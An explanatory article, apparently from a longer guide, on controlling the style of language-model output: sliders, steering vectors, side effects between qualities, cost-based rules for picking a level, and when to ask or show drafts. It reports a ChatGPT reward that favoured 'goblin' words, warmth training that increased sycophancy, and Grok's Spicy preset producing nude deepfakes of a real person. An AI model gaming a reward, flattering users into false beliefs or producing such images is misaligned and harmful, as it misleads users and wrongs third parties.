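The participants' comments are better evidence that sliders help with amounts. One wanted to halve the length of a text in the chat interface, got one a fifth as long, and then had to use degree adverbs to get a longer one. But sliders also need interpretation. Another participant moved a slider to its maximum first, because the values in between meant little until they had seen the limit.

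### Word scores and steering vectors

The slider requires the model to run several times per token, and each additional quality adds another run. An and colleagues avoid the extra runs by using a table of word scores. They counted words in texts that people had labelled as polite, neutral or impolite, and scored each word by how much more common it was in one class than in the others. As the model writes, their method takes the most likely next tokens and adds a fixed bonus to the logits of those with the highest scores. A bonus of 1.5 raises a token's probability relative to tokens without a bonus by a factor of about 4.5.

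With Llama 3.1 8B, the method produced text at the intended reading level (elementary, intermediate or advanced) 84.5 percent of the time, compared with 37.1 percent for prompting. The comparison favors the method because the researchers used a version of Llama that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. Accuracy peaked at a bonus of 1.5 and fell with larger bonuses.

Activation steering changes the model's internal calculations instead of its final scores. As *When control meets large language models* (2026) explains, a developer can average the activations that a model produces for sentences in one style and contrast them with the activations for other styles. The result is a steering vector *v*, a list of numbers that represents the difference. While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations *a*:

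$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

This requires no retraining, and setting λ to zero undoes it. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to texts that researchers had steered towards six emotions. For five of the six, people perceived more of the emotion as λ increased, but above about 0.15 the texts became harder to understand. A developer who offers a slider for such a vector would have to limit it to values well below those at which the model's prose becomes incoherent, and the right limit depends on the emotion.

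The value of 0.15 isn't comparable with the 3 at the top of Zhang and colleagues' slider, because each method has its own units. None of these units matches an amount people would recognise, so a developer has to measure how much warmer or more formal a text seems at each value. Technical access to a model doesn't guarantee better control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting worked better than activation steering overall and was more consistent across broad and specific requests, although steering could match it on the broadest ones.

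### Why one setting disturbs another

If a user chooses More for warmth and then asks for a formal email, the model has two levels to hit. Labroo and colleagues tested this by asking for two qualities at once and varying the level of the second at random. They chose pairs that should be independent, such as humour and persuasiveness. These are the rank correlations for arguments:

| Quality | Llama-11B | Gemma-12B | Qwen-14B |
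|---|---|---|---|
| Humour alone | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour, with persuasiveness varying | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness alone | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Persuasiveness, with humour varying | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Formality alone | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Formality, with assertiveness varying | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Control got worse in every case, most of all for Llama. These models are small by current standards, and the gap between Llama and Qwen suggests that better models can control qualities separately with more success.

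Keeping persuasiveness at the same level throughout did not restore Llama's control of humour (the correlation was 0.51). Apparently, having a second instruction in the prompt was enough to disturb the first. For example, with persuasiveness fixed at level 3 and no humour requested, Llama's argument for online privacy compared modern life to an episode of "Big Brother" without the prize money.

Qualities also interfere with each other because they share words. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of combining a formal style with a child's tone. A child's tone is also informal, so a method that just adds the two styles weakens the formality.

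In the landlord email, setting the formality slider to 1 multiplies the odds of "Dear" by four, raising its probability from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose a warmth slider at 1 halves those odds, because warm emails more often begin with "Hi". With both sliders at 1, the odds only double, and the probability of "Dear" is 33 percent. Raising formality to 1.5 would bring it back to 50 percent. But if warmth has no effect on the choice between "failure" and "fault", the higher formality setting makes that choice more formal than the user wanted. Correcting the greeting with a single slider also changes everything else that slider controls.

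Zhang and colleagues' method also weakened as they controlled more qualities at once. The judged score rose 0.74 points per step when they controlled one quality and 0.43 when they controlled three.

### Side effects of a single request

A request for one quality can change others the user never mentioned. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to show one of 13 qualities, such as friendliness, professionalism or empathy. A judge model compared each reply with a neutral reply of about the same length and decided which showed more of each quality. If a request for one quality had no effect on a second, the styled reply would win the comparison on the second quality half the time.

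For 59.1 percent of the pairs of qualities, replies written to show one quality had a win rate on the other that was at least 10 percentage points away from 50 percent. In everyday conversation, asking for a friendly reply made it seem less professional in six of the eight models. Llama 3.1 8B's friendly replies won only 37.6 percent of 500 comparisons for professionalism. These side effects are hard to predict from the words, since similarity in meaning explained only about 13 percent of the variation in the results.

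*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model was prompted to answer as an expert. The answers had more depth but were also longer, less clear and less direct.

Cho and colleagues then tried to undo some of the side effects with better prompts, activation steering and two kinds of training. These methods often restored the quality that had suffered but commonly weakened the one the user had asked for. The researchers attribute this to the same words and content producing both effects. If a model shows friendliness mainly through jokes and exclamation marks, removing them to make the reply more professional also removes most of the friendliness.

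This suggests that a model should express warmth with markers that have little effect on other qualities. An exclamation mark would make the email to the landlord warmer but less formal. "Thank you for your help with this" would make it warmer and only slightly less formal.

### How "Nerdy" filled ChatGPT with goblins

Training can make a model rely on a single marker without anyone intending it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in some responses asked the team to check those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming until mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

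The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" preset. They received 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everyone else. Some of this came from the preset's prompt, which included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". But the passages OpenAI quotes don't mention creatures.

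The main cause was a reward that OpenAI had created to encourage the Nerdy style. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more likely. Among answers to the same problem, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked.

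OpenAI doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures. A plausible reason is that "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers, so it stands out as a sign of playfulness. Adding a goblin is also easier than being playful throughout. An and colleagues' word scores could have a similar weakness, because they too measure how strongly a word is tied to one style. The researchers guard against this by lowering the scores of words that appear only a few times in their data.

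OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The habit remained much rarer outside the preset, but those responses were 39 times as numerous and contained a third of all goblin mentions. The habit therefore also reached users who had never chosen a nerdy style.

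Training on the model's own writing probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's later training data included answers written by its models, and the data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. Training on these answers made the model more likely to produce the same words, which could then enter the next set of training data.

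OpenAI retired the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered the preset. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added a written instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

### Which habits spread

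A habit that a model learns under one prompt doesn't always spread to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), then counted mentions of goblins under the other prompts. They did the same for three other habits, including false agreement with the user, producing 120 trained models.

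The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some of the other prompts it mostly stayed where the model had learned it. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their usual state before training. The further a prompt moved them, the less the habit spread, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

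They also tested whether closeness to the default causes the spread. They first trained Qwen or Llama to answer under a playful prompt as it would with no prompt, then taught it a habit under the playful prompt. False agreement had been 26 percentage points more common under the playful prompt than elsewhere, and this gap shrank to 5.6 points. For goblins, the gap shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so closeness isn't the whole explanation.

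If the pattern holds for larger models, habits learned under a mild preset may spread to other settings more than those learned under an outlandish one. Friendly is presumably closer to ChatGPT's ordinary manner than Cynical is, so a habit learned under Friendly would be more likely to appear under Default. It would also be harder to notice, since a few extra compliments stand out less than a mention of a goblin.

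To limit this spread, Zhao and colleagues propose a training penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities under a reference prompt drift from their original values. In their experiments, the penalty kept habits within the prompt where the model had learned them. People who chose Nerdy would still have seen the goblins, because the penalty limits where a habit appears, not how strong it becomes. To make the preset mention goblins less often, OpenAI would have had to change the reward as well.

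## Choosing a level when the two errors cost different amounts

A stray mention of a goblin does almost no harm in a joke, but in a letter of complaint to a bank it could make the bank take the complaint less seriously. Overshooting or undershooting the intended warmth or formality by one step also matters more in some texts than in others. Even if a model has the probability of each intended level, it must choose one level to write at, and the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

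### The most plausible reading is not always the best choice

Following the most plausible reading is the best rule only if every miss is equally bad, however large it is. Statisticians use a loss function to specify how bad an error of each size and direction is. The best level is the one with the lowest average loss, so it can change with the loss function.

If everyone who wants more formality clicks More on the formality menu, the probabilities that a user who clicks wants one, two, three or four steps are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One step is the most probable level, so adding one step misses the fewest users, 60 percent, while adding two misses 70 percent. But half of the users missed by adding one step wanted three or four, so they end up two or three steps short. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error, the best level is the one with the smallest average error. Adding one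 step gives an average error of 1.0 steps (0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3), and adding two gives 0.8. The best level is then the median, the first level at which the cumulative probability reaches one half. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the best level is the mean.

| How the cost grows | Best choice | After a click on "More" | After the phrase "more formal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every miss costs the same | Most probable level | 1 | 1 |
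| In proportion to the error | Median | 2 | 1 |
| With the square of the error | Mean | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The last column uses the typed phrase's probabilities of 0.52, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.03. A model that can add only whole steps should round 1.6 up to 2, so the choice of loss function matters in this case too.

Squared costs seem realistic for formality, because one step too many is hardly noticeable and three can make a note read like a legal letter. But the mean depends on the distances between levels, and formality has no natural unit. If the fourth step is so large that it should count as 10 on the scale instead of 4, the mean after a click rises from 2.0 to 2.6, which is closer to three steps than to two, while the median stays at two. As *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) explains, the median remains the best choice even if the scale on which costs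 are proportional to the error is stretched or squeezed. This makes it a safer basis for style requests, where a model may be able to order the levels but not measure the distances between them.

### A rule for unequal costs

Let *u* be the cost of each step of undershoot and *o* the cost of each step of overshoot. If the model adds *a* steps and the user wants *s*, the average cost is:

$$\text{cost}(a) = u\sum_{s>a}(s-a)\,P(s) + o\sum_{s<a}(a-s)\,P(s)$$

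Now consider adding one more step. Let *F*(*a*) be the probability that the user wants *a* steps or fewer. With that probability, the extra step makes an overshoot worse and costs *o*. Otherwise the user wants more than *a* steps, and the extra step saves *u*. It is worth adding if:

$$u\,\big(1-F(a)\big) > o\,F(a), \quad\text{or}\quad F(a) < \frac{u}{u+o}$$

The model should therefore keep adding steps until the cumulative probability reaches *u*/(*u* + *o*). Statisticians call the level where it stops a quantile. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the same rule for forecasts where errors in one direction are worse. Shops use this rule to decide how many newspapers to order, since an unsold copy and a missed sale cost different amounts.

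The cumulative probabilities are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 after a click, and 0.52, 0.91, 0.97 and 1 after the typed phrase.

| Cost per step | Cumulative probability to reach | Steps after a click | Steps after "more formal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| Undershoot costs three times as much | 0.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Overshoot costs three times as much | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The model doesn't need to know exactly how much worse one error is than the other. After a click, two steps is best when undershoot is between 0.67 and 2.33 times as bad as overshoot, and three steps is best when it is between 2.33 and 9 times as bad. For the typed phrase, the best choice is less stable when the two errors are equally bad, because one step has an average penalty of 0.60 and two steps 0.64. Two steps becomes best once undershoot is about 8 percent worse than overshoot, and stays best until undershoot is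 ten times as bad.

The best choice is less extreme when the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. If undershooting is three times as bad as overshooting by the same amount, the best amount to add after a click is then 2.5 steps instead of 3. Adding three steps would overshoot by two for the 40 percent of users who wanted one, and a two-step error is now four times as bad as a one-step error.

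Unequal costs can change a model's choice only if it gives other levels enough probability. Suppose it gives two steps a probability of 0.95, one and three steps 0.02 each, and four steps 0.01. If it applies the cost rule correctly, it will still add two steps, even if one error costs thirty times as much as the other. The models in *On the Same Wavelength?* were overconfident in this way.

### What the user can see and undo

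If the chatbot shows the tenant a draft of the email to the landlord, the tenant can fix an overly stiff version in a few seconds by changing "Dear Mr. Reyes" back to "Hi Sam". If an AI assistant sends the email itself, the landlord may wonder what has gone wrong between them, and the tenant may never find out why the next reply is so curt. Applying too little of a style can be just as hard to undo. An assistant that sends a cold condolence note can't repair it by sending a warmer one an hour later.

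Seeing a draft helps only with errors that the user can recognise. When a user asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models say that this is a hoax. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warmer model might instead begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". Someone who has to ask the question can see that this reply is friendly but can't easily see that it is misleading.

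The same setting can therefore justify different amounts of change in different conversations. If a user has chosen More for warmth, the model might add three steps in a condolence note, where too little warmth is the worse error, and one step in an answer about chest pain. This makes the setting harder to predict, and a user who notices the difference without knowing the reason may decide that the setting is unreliable.

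### Harm that doesn't depend on what the user wanted

In August 2025, Grok Imagine's Spicy preset produced nudity that the user hadn't requested. The image and video generator, from Elon Musk's company xAI, offered four presets for animating a picture: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. In *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), The Verge's Jess Weatherbed describes asking for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at the Coachella festival, choosing one in which the singer wore a skirt and top, and selecting Spicy. In the resulting video, Swift took off most of her clothes.

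Spicy didn't always have this effect, and some of the other clips showed only suggestive dancing. When Weatherbed explicitly asked the image generator for nudity, it returned blank squares, so the vague setting had produced something that an explicit request did not. The result also broke xAI's own policy, which banned pornographic depictions of real people. BBC News' *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* notes that Gizmodo got similar results for other famous women, although Grok blocked some of those videos. The BBC could not verify the videos itself. In a coalition's request for an investigation, Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that Spicy was still producing nude videos on 11 August from images Grok had generated, though the tool did not offer Spicy for real photos that users uploaded.

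Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft legislation on such images, told BBC News that the result was "by design". If she is right, the main fault was the level xAI chose for the preset, rather than how the model interpreted "spicy".

It is tempting to treat the video as a simple overshoot, but that misses most of the harm. Suppose every user who chose Spicy had wanted nudity. The videos would then have matched the intended level exactly, and they would still have wronged Swift, who had chosen nothing. This kind of harm depends on the level the model produces, however close it is to the level the user wants. If each further step adds a harm of *k*, the condition for adding it becomes:

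$$u\,\big(1-F(a)\big) > o\,F(a) + k, \quad\text{or}\quad F(a) < \frac{u-k}{u+o}$$

Suppose that each step of undershoot does 3 units of harm and each step of overshoot does 1. With no further harm, the best response to a click on More is three steps, as before. If each step also does *k* units of further harm, the best response is two steps when *k* is 1 and one step when *k* is 2. When *k* is more than 3, even the first step does more harm than good, although every user who clicked wanted an increase.

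Some harms appear all at once instead of growing gradually, as when a video of a real person goes from suggestive dancing to undressing them. In these cases the model needs a ceiling, and it can pick the best level below it in the usual way. Showing the user a preview doesn't raise the ceiling, because the person shown has no say in what happens to the video next.

### Whether warmth costs accuracy

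Less accurate answers can also harm a user, even when the style is exactly right. The coughing example comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing the content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

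The original models gave wrong answers between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised their error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Warm replies were also shorter, but this explained little of the gap.

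Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the original models, these models had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. This suggests that the damage came from training for warmth rather than from further training in general.

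Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the replies rewritten to be warm and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, or more. In nine comparisons covering general knowledge, medicine and common misconceptions, the warm version scored lower than the version trained on the original replies in four, higher in four and the same in one.

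The two results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Retraining alone can't explain what Ibrahim and colleagues found, because their cold models went through the same retraining. But cold replies are also more direct and concise, which may itself help accuracy, so the original replies are a more neutral comparison. However, Shi and colleagues used only small models and almost ten times as many conversations, which made it easier for general damage from training to hide an effect of tone. They also didn't test how the models trained on the original replies respond to sad users, for whom Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest gap. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) similarly could not attribute the side effects of training on short, confident replies to either style or length alone.

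Applying a style setting through a written instruction may be less risky than applying it through training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm instructions had smaller and less consistent effects than training did. In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on maths problems fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 percent as the instructions became warmer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.6 percent on maths with one long, warm instruction and 39.0 percent with a plain one, possibly because the extra detail helped it reason, but the same long instruction halved its score for medical reasoning. Developers therefore can't take the value of *k* for warmth from a published study and have to measure it on their own model for each kind of task.

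Lowering the warmth is a poor remedy in the conversations where accuracy suffers most. Someone who is sad and mistaken about a medicine probably wants kindness more than usual, so undershooting also does more harm there. It would be better to lower *k* by staying kind and correcting the mistake just as clearly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they leave open whether this would preserve both qualities.

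### Whether brevity costs accuracy

The evidence on short answers is more mixed. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on reliable sources and on false or satirical ones, with either a neutral instruction or one such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the models and reduced their resistance to misinformation by up to 20 percent. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. Explaining that no country had such a plan takes a sentence or two, which is longer than the one word needed to name a country.

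Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite. Limits such as 50 words for a maths problem raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points, apparently because their longer answers had introduced errors. But Hakim tested the limits on only 115 of 1,485 problems, all of which small models had answered better than large ones. Since large models did badly on these problems with the ordinary instruction, many other changes to the instruction might have helped. The limits also did not close the gap between large and small models in reading comprehension, where an answer may have to combine several sentences of a passage.

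*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that almost all models were more accurate when they answered a simple question in one sentence than when they had to supply the same facts in a longer answer. This is better evidence for asking for one thing at a time than for shortening an answer that needs to be long.

These results suggest that cutting words is harmless, or even helpful, until it removes words the answer needs. In the rule, *k* can therefore be negative for the first few steps of brevity and positive after that. A good short answer to a question with a false premise would drop the greeting and the background but keep the correction.

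When told to leave something out, models can also drop useful content. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), researchers told models only to avoid openers such as "Certainly!" or "Great question!", but the rest of the response could also lose detail and structure. The researchers' explanation is that the usual opener leads a model into the kind of detailed answer that followed it in training. Someone who asks a chatbot to skip the flattery could therefore get a thinner answer without knowing it.

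A brevity instruction caused a similar problem in Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models write software. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than the model before it, so on 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. In a later, broader set of tests, the instruction lowered performance on one test by 3 percent, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

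Anthropic says the instruction hurt code quality in combination with other changes, so it may have done less damage alone. Still, a limit on the model's messages to users affected the work itself, despite the exception. Users could see at once that the messages were shorter, but they had no easy way to tell that the limit had also made the code worse.

### The case against caution

Choosing a low level would be a mistake for most style requests, though a developer who reads about heart attacks and deepfakes could easily conclude that it is the safe policy everywhere.

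If a model treats overshoot as three times as bad as undershoot, it responds to every click on More with a single step. Sixty percent of the users who clicked get less than they wanted, and nobody gets more than they wanted. Those who wanted four steps get a quarter of the change and could reasonably conclude that the setting is broken. Caution also compounds when several parties apply it separately. If a developer sets More a third below what users want, and the model then reduces that by a third, users get only 44 percent of the change they asked for.

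Claude Code offers some evidence that a low default can do harm even when users can ask for more, which is the usual defence of a low level. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits had made the tool seem frozen. In its own tests, medium had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show that the level could be changed, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored a higher default, after users had said that they would rather start high and turn the level down for simple tasks. This evidence is limited because reasoning effort is not a style, and some of those who stayed on medium may have been content.

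When someone asks for blunt criticism, being too gentle does more harm than being too harsh. Suppose a researcher wants a blunt review of a grant application. If the review is too harsh, it stings, but the researcher can see the problem and ask for a gentler one. If it is too gentle, the researcher can't distinguish it from an honest review of a strong application, and may discover the error only when the funder rejects the application and it is too late to fix. Evidence on accuracy also supports erring toward bluntness. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be direct and neutral lost little or no accuracy, while the warm ones endorsed more false beliefs.

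When only the user has to live with the result, the choice of level should depend on how bad each error is for the user. A developer has its own reasons to fear overshoot more than users do, because an embarrassing overshoot can end up in a news story, while a feeble response to a setting rarely does. Someone who opens a menu and clicks More has already given some indication of how much they mind undershoot, because the default was too low for them and bothered them enough to act.

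A warning against excess can push a model too far in the other direction. Shi and colleagues tested an instruction to respond warmly to emotional content but not to add unnecessary warmth. The model applied the second part too strictly and gave too little support to people with mental health questions. Developers have to calibrate such a warning as carefully as the setting it limits.

Under the formula for harm per step, a model has reason to stop earlier when going further would harm third parties or reduce accuracy in ways users can't see. Where neither harm exists, as in a birthday message, the formula gives no reason to be less warm than the user wants.

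### What happens when users exaggerate

People who keep getting less than they ask for may start asking for more than they want. Whether this makes the words unreliable for everyone depends on how many people do it.

Suppose "a bit", "more", "much" and "vastly more formal" mean one, two, three and four steps, and users want these amounts with the usual probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A cautious model gives one step less than each phrase means. If all users notice and move up one phrase, most get what they want. For example, someone who wants two steps says "much" and receives two. Only the 10 percent who want four steps get too little, because they have no stronger phrase to use. The phrases have weakened, as "terribly" once did, but they still carry 1.57 bits of information about what the user wants, compared with 1.85 before.

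The result is worse if only half of the users exaggerate. Even if the model gives up its caution and tries to give people what they mean, it can't tell the two groups apart:

| Phrase | Steps wanted by plain speakers | Steps wanted by exaggerators | Model's best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A bit more formal" | 1 | (not used) | 1 |
| "More formal" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| "Much more formal" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "Vastly more formal" | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 (tied with 4) |

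The phrases now carry only 1.06 bits of information. If the model breaks the tie by choosing three steps, 60 percent of the plain speakers get one step less than they want, but only 10 percent of the exaggerators do. Other people's exaggeration therefore mostly hurts the plain speakers, which gives them a reason to exaggerate too.

Once everyone has switched to the next stronger phrase, the information recovers to 1.57 bits. But if the model then becomes cautious again, the process repeats. After three rounds everyone says "vastly", so the word no longer indicates the amount. People who type can delay this by inventing stronger phrases, but people who use a menu can't go beyond More.

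The proportions in this example are invented, and real users would adapt unevenly. A model that remembers a user's earlier requests could also learn that this person's "much" means two steps. Usage data could show whether users learn to exaggerate when a model is cautious. If they do, strong degree words should become more common after a model starts to hold back, and complaints about overshoot should rise sharply if it later returns to full-strength responses.

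## When to ask, when to show a draft, and how to use corrections

When a model can't tell how much a user means by "much", it can often do better by writing a draft and letting the user correct it than by asking. A question takes the user's time, and the answer may be no clearer than the request.

### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer would reduce the expected cost of a wrong guess by more than it costs the user to reply. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formula for this. In terms of costs, the value of a question *q* is:

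$$\text{value}(q) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(a)] - \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\min_a \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(a) \mid y]\Big] - c$$

The first term is the average loss from the best guess the model can make now. The second is the average loss from its best guess after hearing an answer *y*, averaged over the possible answers. The last, *c*, is the loss from the interruption.

Suppose the tenant has clicked More for formality, and each step of error in either direction carries a penalty of 1. The best guess is two steps, with an average penalty of 0.8. Even a question that would reveal the exact level is therefore worth asking only if the burden of replying is less than 0.8 on the same scale. After the typed phrase "more formal", the limit is 0.6, because the model can infer the level more accurately from the phrase than from the click. If the penalty for overshooting is three times the penalty for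 undershooting, the best guess after a click falls to one step and the limit rises to 1.0.

These limits apply to a single text. If the effort of replying is 1, the question isn't worth asking for one email. But if the tenant will write to the landlord ten times and wants the same formality each time, one answer saves up to 8. A model should therefore ask more readily about lasting preferences than about a single message.

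People seem to weigh uncertainty and the effort of answering in a similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people how they would respond in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. Uncertainty about the customer's taste made them more likely to ask, but only when there were eight drinks to list. With four, they tended to list them all.

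In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they were to ask before following an instruction. Some uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100. Making the possible mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised it by only about 4.5 points.

### Why questions about degree can disappoint

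If a chatbot asks the tenant "How formal should it be?", the answer may well be "fairly formal". Suppose everyone who wants one, two or three steps would answer "somewhat", and only those who want four would answer "a lot". The average loss after a click would then fall from 0.8 to 0.6, a quarter of the reduction a precise answer would give. If everyone answered "somewhat", the loss wouldn't fall at all. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes more generally that an answer has no information value if it changes neither what an agent believes nor what it does next.

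Tsvilodub and colleagues found a hint of this in their second experiment. Uncertainty had a clearer effect on questions about which object the speaker meant than on questions about how or when to do something. They suggest that "how" questions may reduce uncertainty less because their answers are so open-ended.

Closed questions avoid some of the vagueness. Dong and colleagues limit their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, mainly so that it can calculate how likely each answer is. Asking "A small change or a big one?" after a user clicks More reduces the average loss from 0.8 to 0.4, if users who want one or two steps answer "small".

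The best dividing line for a question depends on how likely each size of change already is. After the typed phrase "more formal", the same question saves only 0.18 of a possible 0.60, because 91 percent of users want a small change. Asking "Is a very light edit enough?" instead separates a one-step change from the rest and saves 0.48.

A question about one specific feature can be better still. "Should I call him Sam or Mr. Reyes?" has a definite answer, which also shows roughly how formal the rest of the email should be.

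### Drafts, samples and stated assumptions

Asking is one way to get more information from the user. The table compares several, using the probabilities after a click and counting each step of error as 1.

| What the model does | What the user does | Average error left |
|---|---|---|
| Adds two steps, with no chance of correction | Nothing | 0.8 |
| Asks "A small change or a big one?" | Answers | 0.4 |
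| Shows two samples, at one and three steps | Reads both and picks one | 0.4 |
| Shows a draft at two steps and revises it once | Reads it and corrects it if necessary | 0.1 |
| Asks for a number from 1 to 4 on a scale both understand | Answers | 0 |

The draft does well because 30 percent of users want two steps and don't need to reply. Another 40 percent reply "less formal" and get one step. The remaining 30 percent reply "more formal" and get three steps, which is right for two-thirds of them. If the other third ask once more, everyone gets the right level after an average of 0.8 corrections per user, whereas even a perfect question requires one answer from every user.

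This comparison depends on the draft being quick to read, as an email to a landlord would be. A 30-page report takes much longer, so the model could show its opening paragraph first.

Two samples take longer to read than one draft, but they help users who don't know what they want until they see the alternatives. The samples should differ enough to make the choice easy. If users can also answer "in between", the average error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

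A stated assumption is a sentence added to a draft, such as "I kept first names because your message used them." The user doesn't need to reply if the assumption is right, and the sentence points out a choice they might have missed.

The number in the last row is hard to use because few users know what "formality 3" looks like. Numbers work best for things people already count, such as words.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that decides whether to ask a question first or to act and let the user correct it. The assistant keeps a few guesses about what the user means and simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a reply. It then chooses the option with the higher expected value, after subtracting a penalty for the words that both sides have to read and write.

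The researchers tested the method on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. With a small Llama model, the assistant asked fewer questions when the user could correct its replies, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than with any other method they compared. This supports showing a draft when corrections take little effort, but simulated users don't get tired of correcting drafts.

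### When an action can't be undone

A draft loses its advantage if an AI assistant sends the email without showing it to the user first. If a step of error is ten times as bad in a sent email as in a draft, the best guess after a click has an average penalty of 8, and most useful questions are worth the interruption. Showing the draft before sending it keeps the error easy to fix. If the assistant has forty letters to send, it can show the first one and apply the corrections to the rest.

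Information also becomes less useful as the work proceeds. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at different points. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40 percent of the time. This rose to 78 percent when agents learned the goal after 10 percent of the expected actions, but only to 50 percent when they learned it after 30 percent. After 70 percent, learning the goal no longer helped.

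Asking about a missing input, such as which file to use, kept some of its value until about halfway through the task. Tone is more like a goal when it shapes a whole document, so a model should ask about it before writing. However, a finished letter is easier to revise than most of the work the agents were doing.

The researchers also ran 100 sessions with each of three models that were free to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 percent of the way through, too late to help much with a missing goal. Newer models have since replaced all three.

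### Whether models can learn to ask better

More reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to make a model ask questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few. They think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer under one interpretation instead of considering whether to check that interpretation.

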